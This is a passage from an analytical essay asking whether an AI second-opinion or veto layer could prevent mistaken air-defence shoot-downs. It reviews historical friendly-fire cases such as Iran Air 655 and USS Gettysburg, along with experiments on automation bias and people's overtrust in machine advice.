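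A large overlap is much easier to detect. If the machine repeats 60 per cent of the crew's false alarms, 950 harmless contacts should produce about 11 shared false alarms, compared with one if the mistakes were independent. A navy could collect that many judgements in simulators and at least rule out a machine that mostly repeats its crews' mistakes. It would have to repeat the test after major software updates, because a new version can make fewer errors overall but share a larger proportion of them with crews.

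## What past mistaken shoot-downs show

Simulators can show how often a machine repeats a crew's mistakes, but they can't fully reproduce a night when the data link has been failing for hours and the crew believes missiles are on the way. Inquiries into mistaken shoot-downs fill part of that gap. The better ones record what the sensors picked up, how the contact got its label, whether anyone objected before the launch, and how much time there was to act on an objection. None of the crews involved had an AI second opinion, so whether one would have helped is a matter of judgement.

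### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the southern Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In one version of the story, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner and the crew ignored the identification.

The US Navy's own inquiry supports only part of that. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) draws on the ship's data tapes, which show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its air corridor and sending the transponder code that the airport had given it. Aegis collected accurate data but did not use them to identify the aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The contact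 was first labelled "unidentified assumed hostile", and an operator relabelled it as an F-14, a fighter that Iran flew. The crew therefore had no machine identification to ignore, although a program could have made one from the data Aegis had collected.

The F-14 label probably came from a stray radio reply. The operator had pointed a separate IFF device at Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield, and it stayed set on the airfield as the airliner flew away. The device briefly showed a military code that Iranian F-14s were known to use. Investigators thought the code might have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The code never reappeared. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the label.

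In the last minute or so, another operator kept reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. A Navy medical team thought stress might have led him to reject data that did not fit the attack he expected. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed these reports on without checking the console in front of him. He told the inquiry that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large screens shared by the senior officers could not show altitude in real time.

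Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the Vincennes detecting the aircraft and its captain, Will Rogers, deciding to fire. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, with one of the ship's guns out of action. He learned of a possible air threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute to make the decision. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but held off, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.

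A program that compared the track with information already on board could have given strong reasons not to fire. Besides the climb and the code, it could have used an airline timetable sent to ships in the area five days earlier. The timetable listed Flight 655 for Sundays, and 3 July was a Sunday. The crew could treat the flight's 27-minute late departure as suspicious, but a program could easily allow for the delay.

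It is less clear whether Rogers would have heeded the objection, because two senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought a correct altitude report probably would not have settled the matter, since even a climbing aircraft was low enough to attack. He also pointed out that an attacker could send a civil code or fly along an air corridor. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, a warning that the contact was not an F-14 would have changed little, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been closing on the ship without answering its calls. A warning that the contact matched Flight 655 would have been harder to dismiss, and a veto triggered by that match would have stopped the launch.

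The ship did send radio warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. But challenging airliners can also endanger them. A month earlier, a British Airways flight landing at Dubai turned as USS Halyburton directed and had a near miss with another airliner. A machine that prompted crews to challenge every doubtful contact could cause more such incidents.

The first official account also repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The inquiry found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. Officials then promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.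 Crowe also asked the Navy to consider displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the shared screens. This would have shown everyone that the reports of a descent were false, without software that could recognise an airliner.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24 "Hinds". They were under the control of an AWACS, an aircraft with a large radar and a team of controllers, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*.

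Several checks should have prevented the F-15s from shooting down the helicopters. The F-15s queried them by IFF, but the helicopters were using a code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone. The AWACS controllers had tracked the helicopters as friendly earlier that morning but did not warn the fighters. The lead pilot flew past to look at the helicopters but misidentified them, then took an ambiguous reply from the second pilot as confirmation. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for the US Congress, notes that the Air Force's inquiry focused on command and control problems, including gaps in what individuals knew.

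Lack of time was not the main problem, because the helicopters were not attacking anyone and several minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shots. A program relying on the same IFF code would have made the same mistake, but one that compared the fighters' targets with the AWACS's earlier tracks could have flagged the error. Even if the helicopters had been Hinds, a veto that let them fly on for a few minutes would probably have done little harm.

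The case also shows the risk of relying on the number of checks. The controllers, the second pilot and the IFF query were all second opinions, but each person could assume that someone else would report a problem.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system made the first mistake, classifying the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado was the second of two jets returning to their base in Kuwait, and both of its crew died. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, compares the American and British inquiries. It reports that the American board found that the battery had fired in self-defence and that the jet's IFF was probably not working. The Royal Air Force's board also criticised the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for firing and the Patriot crew's training.

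The battery lacked the communications equipment that would have connected it to people with a better view of the sky, so they could not object. But the British board thought a deliberate pause before firing might have been enough to prevent the shoot-down. No one was expecting anti-radiation missiles in that area, and with more data the system might have corrected its classification. A second program applying the same criteria at the same moment would probably have made the same classification, so a short enforced delay might have helped more, though it would be dangerous against a real anti-radiation missile.

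The crew's training discouraged such a pause. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who said of the crowded air battles in training that "all it trains you to do is just react".

Less than two weeks after the Tornado shoot-down, a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and fired on it, killing the pilot. Jets and ballistic missiles fly so differently that a program should be able to tell them apart from a clean track, but interference between Patriot radars placed close together may have created a false missile track. If so, any program reading those radars would have had the same false data, and only a different sensor or the jet's own position reports could have exposed the mistake.

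### Ukraine International 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for retaliation. A few hours later, a short-range air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard.

Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had not realigned the radar properly after the unit moved. The directions it gave were wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran's airport seemed to be approaching the city from another direction. The operator tried to report the contact to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He reportedly fired without the approval the rules required, less than a minute after he noticed the aircraft. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, criticised Iran's report for giving too little evidence, and the account of the misaligned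 radar rests largely on Iran's word.

If that account is right, checking the contact against a timetable could have made things worse. The program would have found no airliner due where the radar wrongly placed this one, and the crew might have taken that as evidence of an attack. A better program would have compared all the radar traffic with the positions that airliners were broadcasting. Every contact would have been displaced by the same angle, so the fault would have been obvious, perhaps before the airliner took off.

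The approval rule was already a form of required concurrence, with a command centre in place of a machine. But nothing physically enforced it, so the launcher could still fire when no answer came. A physical lock would have saved the airliner. It would also have prevented the unit from firing at a real cruise missile until someone restored communications, which is a serious drawback when an enemy may try to jam them.

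### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Gettysburg case shows how a crew can misidentify its own side's aircraft even when all of them carry modern equipment to prevent this. The Navy released its investigation, with many passages blacked out, on 4 December 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong.

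#### Before the launch

Gettysburg ran air and missile defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, according to The War Zone. The ship rejoined the group in the Red Sea a few days before the shoot-down and took no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. One strike group official told investigators that he would have liked more than two days of sailing together beforehand, because the ships had no chance to try alternatives when a procedure failed.

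The equipment had been failing for weeks. Shukla reports that the ship's log recorded an average of 11 failures a day in Mode 5, the current encrypted form of IFF, during the week before the incident. In the last five hours, the IFF failed and had to be reset five times. Nobody reported this to the strike group's command, whose standing orders required every ship to have working IFF. The Link 16 data link was also down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., Greenwich time.

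Several things then made the picture worse:

- The Houthis responded to the American attack sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to air defence. Gettysburg's captain was surprised by this and called his superiors to raise his concern.
- The watch changed while jets were still returning, and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times.
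- The ship reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the launches.
- The radar aircraft overhead, an E-2D Hawkeye, was having trouble with its own radar.

Two Super Hornets that had been refuelling other jets were on their way back to the carrier, but some of the people on watch believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

#### The launches

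In Shukla's timeline, Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks at 11:23 p.m. and announced its first shot, in self-defence, a minute later. The second shot followed about 40 seconds after the first. Marine Corps Times puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26. Either timeline would have left only a minute or two for a second opinion. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and the second jet narrowly escaped.

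The objections came too late or did not get through. At 11:25, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the crew had called a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire or break off the attack for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop. By the end of those five minutes, both missiles had finished their flights, so an order could not have affected them. But Gettysburg's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet, which was still at risk until someone stopped the shooting, though they never fired at it.

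The helicopter's crew had no warning either. Its commander saw a missile pass overhead, according to Business Insider. Shukla writes that the first launch dazzled the crew's night-vision goggles and that Gettysburg fired again while the helicopter was close by.

The investigation found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, though earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew assumed that IFF and the data link would identify a friendly jet, but the equipment was faulty, and they were misled when it showed nothing.

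#### A veto that may already have existed

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its report, and the published findings do not confirm his most important details. Eyer says Gettysburg's missile system automatically sends an IFF query before any launch and will not fire at a target that gives a valid encrypted reply. If he is right, the ship already had an automatic check that could block a launch, and it allowed both shots because it received no valid reply.

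According to Eyer, one operator received a friendly reply from the first jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the radar found the jet again, someone labelled it a missile. A second operator recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but a known software fault delayed the message. Someone on the carrier also said over the air-defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act.

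If these details are right, the ship twice had the correct answer and lost it. Software might have recovered it by remembering the earlier reply and predicting where the jet would reappear, but could not have done so from the current track alone.

Some evidence does not depend on Eyer. Shukla reports that the first jet was flying at 300 knots (about 560 kilometres an hour) and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. That is slow for a cruise missile, so a program could have flagged the label as doubtful from the radar track alone. A program connected to the carrier's landing traffic could have flagged it on much stronger evidence. But one that relied on IFF, Link 16 and the direction of flight would probably have produced the same identification as the crew, because the jet gave no visible friendly reply and was descending towards the ships.

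#### The repairs

The Navy found that the IFF problem affected more than cruisers. The War Zone reports that the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shoot-down and has started 15 training initiatives. The Navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure lessons from accidents get into training. A senior official told reporters that he could not be fully confident the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

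These repairs fit the case for fixing the basics before buying a second-opinion layer. With working IFF, the veto that Eyer describes should have blocked both shots. Training should help with the other failure, which was that people on the ship and the carrier had reasons to doubt the label but could not get the captain to hear them. A machine's warning would have been one more demand on his attention in the same minute.

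### Kuwait, Hormuz and Minab, 2026

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in early March 2026, during the war with Iran. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members had ejected. Press accounts said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired the missiles. That may be right, but it is not an official finding, because Central Command's statement did not specify a weapon.

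New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* considers both a Kuwaiti Hornet and a Patriot battery as possible culprits. It also asks whether all three jets failed to answer IFF or the crew or software on the firing side failed to recognise their replies. A shared cause, such as a wrong code loaded into all three jets or a fault in the equipment that queried them, is more likely than three separate transponder failures on one flight. If a fighter pilot fired, a check installed only in missile batteries would not have prevented the losses.

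Even less is known about the F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. A drone boat rescued the pilot. IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) reports that American officials were investigating possible friendly fire but had not ruled out hostile fire or a mechanical failure. World Israel News' *'WSJ': US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* (2026) cites the Washington Post as reporting that the Pentagon was treating an Iranian missile hit as the likely cause. Iran's military said another American F-16 shot the jet down. The case is not yet evidence for or against a second-opinion layer.

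The strike on the school in Minab, discussed earlier, was a planned attack on a fixed target. In such attacks, staff usually have time to check the target record and can postpone the strike if they have doubts. A program that consulted only the outdated target database would have repeated the database's error, but one with recent evidence would have had a much better chance of preventing the attack than any program aboard Gettysburg had of preventing the shoot-down.

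### Would a second opinion have helped?

The answer depends mainly on what evidence the program would have used. The table leaves out the F-15Es and the F-16 because too little is known about them.

| Case | Program using the same data as the people who attacked | Program with evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Probably right, but the captain might have ignored a warning | Right, but hardly needed |
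| Black Hawks | Wrong too if it relied on IFF | Probably right, using the AWACS's earlier tracks |
| Tornado | Probably wrong too, at least at first | Probably right, but the battery had no link to the evidence |
| F/A-18 in 2003 | Possibly wrong too, if the radar track was false | Might have been right |
| Ukraine International 752 | Wrong too | Probably right, if it had noticed the misaligned radar |
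| USS Gettysburg | Probably wrong too, though the jet's speed was a clue | Probably right, but easy to miss in the time available |
| Minab school | Wrong too | Probably right, with time to act |

The Vincennes shoot-down is the only clear case in which the ship's own current data would have been enough to prevent the mistake. In most of the others, someone else nearby had better evidence. The AWACS crew had tracked the Black Hawks, staff at Tehran's airport knew which airliner had just taken off, and Truman's approach controllers were expecting the Super Hornets. A second-opinion layer could have helped most by bringing that evidence to the person about to fire.

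The layer therefore depends on communications, which were often part of the failure. The Patriot battery had no proper link, the Iranian operator's message did not get through, and Gettysburg's data link had been failing for hours. A layer that used the same links would often have lost its outside evidence when the crew most needed it. It could store some evidence on board in advance, such as timetables and the planned return times of friendly jets, but this would not include late changes like those on the night of the Gettysburg shoot-down.

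The captain of the Vincennes might well have ignored a machine's advice, since he was fighting gunboats and had reasons to distrust signs of a civil flight. Advice could also have been ignored on the Gettysburg, where human objections did not get through. A machine veto would have avoided that problem in both cases, if the machine had the right evidence.

### What a record of failures leaves out

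The cases that investigators have explained all ended badly, as did CNA's incidents of civilian harm, so they do not show how many shots at real attackers a machine with a veto would have blocked. Around the time of the Gettysburg mistake, the Truman group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. If every ship had carried a machine veto that wrongly blocked one good shot in ten, with independent errors, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that it blocked at least one of those four shots.

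Earlier failures to respond to real threats also contributed to some mistaken shoot-downs. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire back. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Vincennes was operating under those rules a year later, and fear of another attack like the one on Stark helps to explain why Rogers fired. A history that covered only mistaken shoot-downs would omit that part of the explanation.

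The record also omits most near misses. Business Insider reports that a German warship mistakenly fired on an American Reaper drone in February 2024 and missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned. An American official told reporters after the F-16 crash that incidents close to friendly fire were common in the Strait of Hormuz, where pilots have to fly near the drones and missiles they are chasing. Near misses could show which checks work. For instance, investigators would learn a good deal from knowing why Gettysburg's crew did not fire at the third Super Hornet.

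The cases also do not show how often crews correctly leave harmless aircraft alone. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through one Gulf control centre in one week of July 1988, and the investigators of Flight 655 had no reason to estimate how many false alarms a hypothetical program would have raised about the other flights.

Investigators also know from the start that the contact was friendly, so a slow speed or a late departure stands out to them, but a crew sees many odd details about contacts that really are hostile. A fairer test would run the software on recordings from whole deployments, including routine traffic, correct shots and near misses, without giving it the outcomes. Vincennes was recording its tracks and its operators' button presses second by second in 1988, so navies have been able to collect much of the necessary data for decades.

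## What people do when a machine disagrees with them

Testing identification software on old recordings would show how often it was right, but not whether a crew would have listened to it. People can follow a machine when it is wrong (automation bias) or reject its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion). Either error makes an advisory check less useful, because the check helps most when crews act on its correct objections and ignore its mistaken ones.

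Published experiments in which a machine disagrees with serving missile crews are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from officer cadets, paid online volunteers and Swedish radiologists. It suggests that people's reactions depend heavily on whether they can check the machine's answer themselves.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the closest test. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same exercise in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, they included only people aged 25 or under who had been to university.

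All participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. An AI or a human analyst then offered its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was right only about half the time. They also described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

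Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could compare the picture with a guide. On the AI's advice, cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). Those totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In a second analysis, limited to wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

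The real gap may be wider, because wrong advice can only make people give up a right answer if they had one. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, which is little better than guessing. If both groups did about as well in the easier timed rounds, cadets gave up a right answer roughly one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and the public roughly one time in three.

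The paper's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. They put it at 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, from which Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. But 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice at all, including rounds where the AI agreed with them. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. If cadets were as accurate as in practice, they would have started out wrong in under a quarter of the rounds with correct advice, so genuine rejections could hardly exceed 12 per cent of the total. (The paper also cites Iran Air 655 as a case of aversion, although the Navy's inquiry found no machine identification for the crew to reject.)

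Changes from wrong to right were rare too. If the advice was right in half the rounds, the published percentages imply that each group corrected a mistake on the AI's advice in only about 5 or 6 per cent of rounds. On that rough estimate, the advice helped the cadets about as often as it hurt them, and it hurt the public more often than it helped. An adviser that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance, so neither result shows how people would treat a good one.

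#### What the cadets responded to

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they had described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public, who changed their answers in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of rounds. The paper's tables give higher overall rates of switching than its text, but in both the cadets switched much less often than the public. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to either group.

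The cadets in this experiment were responding to a label, because the description gave them no information about how often the adviser was right. Kahn and colleagues take their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to trust a tested system more than an untested one. But a navy that oversold its software could expect the same response.

The researchers think military training and courses on AI may explain why the cadets did better, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task itself, all came from one country, and were the 45 per cent of those invited who chose to complete the survey. They took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter because the pictures had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. That argument seems hasty, because chatbots and their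 mistakes became familiar to a great many people during those years.

Applying the result to a missile crew requires several further assumptions. The cadets had about as long for their first identification as a destroyer captain may have to decide about a ballistic missile, but neither paper describes a time limit for weighing the advice. The cadets were also students with nothing else to attend to, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Evidence on how danger would change their behaviour is limited and conflicting. Horowitz and Kahn summarise earlier research as showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Pearson et al. (2016) describe a 2012 experiment by Lyons and Stokes in which 40 people relied on automation more in riskier scenarios, though Pearson et al. had doubts about the experiment's methods.

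The design also missed errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. This matters because an advisory check would be silent about most contacts, and a crew could come to treat that silence as approval.

#### Who changes their mind

The nine-country study gives a better idea of which people are likely to defer. Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after hearing advice. When the adviser was an AI, those who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every one right. People also switched more in the harder rounds. Both patterns are reasonable, since someone who is guessing has more to gain from advice.

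Horowitz and Kahn also scored people on their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience of using it. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If that is right, a crew given a one-day course on a new identification system could be more inclined to defer to it than a crew given no course. The estimate for the highest scores rests on few people, however, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

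To find out whether people were right to switch, Horowitz and Kahn counted the switches that corrected a mistake and those that introduced one. Among people who had done poorly in practice, corrections made up about half of these switches for those with little background in AI and nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. So knowing more about AI seems to have helped unskilled people choose when to listen to the machine, an ability that an advisory check depends on.

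### When people cannot look again

Deference was far more common in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They told participants to imagine directing armed drones and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets for about two-thirds of a second each. Half the pictures carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants chose from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

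The robot introduced itself as fallible. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants in half the rounds, whether they were right or wrong. In the first experiment, 135 people met it in a laboratory, either as a life-sized machine or as a projection on a screen. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 72.1 per cent before they heard its opinion, and fell to 53.8 per cent in the rounds where it disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online. They reversed their identification 67.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65 per cent to 41.3 per cent.

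These percentages give a rough estimate of how often people changed their answers in each direction, assuming their first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as in the others.

| Out of 100 disagreements with the robot | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer | 34 | 19 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 38 | 46 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20 | 22 |
| Kept a wrong answer | 8 | 13 |

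When the robot disagreed with them, people in the laboratory gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were mistaken. The same calculation shows no such ability in the online group, although Holbrook and colleagues found it in both groups using a statistical model that allows for differences between participants. Even in the laboratory, the ability was too weak to help. Participants were right much more often than not, so the robot, which objected at random, was usually disputing a right answer.

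A useful machine would disagree mostly when the person was wrong, so the same willingness to reverse a decision would improve accuracy. The experiments are therefore more a measure of how little participants did to find out whether the robot was any good than a forecast of harm. The robot disagreed with them about six times in 12 rounds, and on average they still rated it as intelligent. They never learned which answers were correct, and many crews also lacked that feedback.

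Holbrook's participants probably gave way so much more often than the cadets because their task was different. A cadet who heard a conflicting opinion could compare the aircraft with a guide, at least in the easier rounds. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and they rated their confidence at about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answers after a disagreement had started at about 66, compared with about 49 for those who reversed.

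A missile crew could be in either position, depending on how the alert is worded. An alert that reads "friendly, 92 per cent" gives the crew nothing to check, but if it reads "matches Flight 655, 27 minutes late, climbing", somebody can verify at least one of the three claims on another console. Writing the alert the second way would take very little extra effort and should help the crew reject a mistaken warning as well as accept a correct one, if there is time to check.

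#### Firing and holding fire

Participants were more willing to reverse an identification when they had first taken the target for enemies than when they had taken it for civilians, so they accepted advice to spare a target more readily than advice to attack it. This is encouraging for a second opinion meant to prevent wrong engagements, but the participants were in no danger themselves. A captain who believes a missile is about to hit the ship has a strong reason to favor attacking.

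When the robot agreed with people, they kept their answer almost every time and their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Software that relied on the same faulty data as a crew could give the crew the same false confidence.

The robot's appearance mattered little, and its physical presence made no measurable difference to people's decisions. People changed their minds 67.9 per cent of the time when the disagreement came from a robot with a human shape and expressive gestures, and 65.1 per cent when it came from a plain machine that used a text box. An icon on a radar screen might be nearly as persuasive as a humanlike robot.

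People's own accounts of how they treat machines can give a different impression. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. Some of the contrast may be because moral advice differs from target recognition. Even so, a navy that wanted to know whether its crews trusted the software too much would need to record their decisions as well as ask their opinions.

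### Telling people how good the machine is

IFF also exists for soldiers' rifles, which query a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. A missing reply is as ambiguous as it is from an aircraft, so the soldier has to know how far to trust the device. Researchers were studying how people used such aids well before the current wave of AI.

In early work, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated detector. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), they reported that students who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might make mistakes restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that reliance was unwarranted.

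A Canadian defence research project then tried telling people how reliable an aid was. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three experiments by a University of Toronto team on simulated aids. Participants' trust in an aid did not necessarily match its reliability, but still guided how much they used the aid. In work by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, people who had been told the aid's reliability adjusted their reliance on the aid more appropriately than people who had to work out its reliability for themselves.

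Neyedli and others on the team also compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants got better at telling friends from enemies when a graphic visibly degraded as the aid became less reliable. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined the identification with its reliability than when the two appeared separately. These results support the Pentagon's request for alerts with confidence scores. They also suggest that the score should be part of the track symbol, because a crew member may never look for it in another window.

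The score has to be accurate, because people respond to claims about a machine as well as to its performance. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people advice from an imperfect aid during a target-detection task. People were more willing to follow the advice when the aid was introduced as an expert and reported high confidence. The cadets' reaction to the words "extensive testing" fits this pattern.

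An accurate score also has to reflect current conditions. Software that is right 95 per cent of the time in a quiet exercise may do much worse when its IFF data are stale and radar coverage is reduced, as they were on USS Gettysburg. The exercise figures would then encourage the crew to trust the software too much.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Feldman and colleagues expected the same of crews whose system was repeatedly right. A more accurate machine can still reduce total harm because it gives people fewer wrong answers to follow, but they are more likely to accept each one. This strengthens the case for the exercises Ruzic wants, which include deliberately wrong advice.

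### A second opinion about a first machine

In the experiments described so far, people had one adviser. A real crew would often have two, because a machine already helps produce the label that the new layer checks. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested a similar arrangement in three experiments, although the participants were judging film reviews.

Each participant read 20 reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative. An AI offered an answer for each one, and it was right on 15 and wrong on five. Some participants also saw a second opinion. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they rejected. Since people saw the AI's answer before giving their own, the experiments cannot show how many changed their minds from right to wrong or from wrong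 to right.

#### Always on display

In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinions came from other volunteers. The researchers grouped those volunteers by whether they agreed with the AI about 77, 50 or 30 per cent of the time. All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. People became less likely to accept the AI's answer, right or wrong, when a second opinion contradicted it, but did not become more likely to accept it when a second opinion supported it.

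When the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Over 20 reviews, the second opinion therefore prevented about 0.6 of a mistake and caused about 0.9. With the same two effects, it would have raised accuracy only if the AI had been right less than about two-thirds of the time. Lu and colleagues note that, in general, the more accurate the first AI is, the more likely a constant second opinion is to make decisions worse.

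Most contacts around a warship are harmless, and its combat system presumably labels most of them correctly. A second opinion that made crews doubt every label a little could therefore add more mistakes than it removed. Whether that was acceptable would depend on which mistakes it added. Briefly doubting a correct "friendly" label may do little harm, but doubting a correct "hostile" label may let an incoming missile through.

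The experiment is a poor guide to what a good machine could do, for two reasons. The second opinions were weak. The three groups of volunteers were right about 72, 52 and 42 per cent of the time, judging by how often they agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong, so the last group did worse than chance. The participants also hurried. Half finished the whole task within 176 seconds, or under nine seconds for each review of 280 to 300 words. Many cannot have read the reviews properly, and people who have not looked at the evidence can do little with two conflicting opinions except pick one.

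A crew short of time might be left with the same choice. Participants whose second opinions often contradicted the AI spent longer on each review than those without a second opinion. The delay hardly matters for a film review, but a captain with 9 to 15 seconds has little time to resolve a disagreement between two machines.

The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. The researchers used the same volunteers' answers but told some participants that another AI had produced them. The label made no significant difference overall. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, over-reliance fell in three of them, and accuracy was significantly lower in two. A navy should not assume that a crew will discount a bad objection because it comes from a machine.

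#### Only when someone asks

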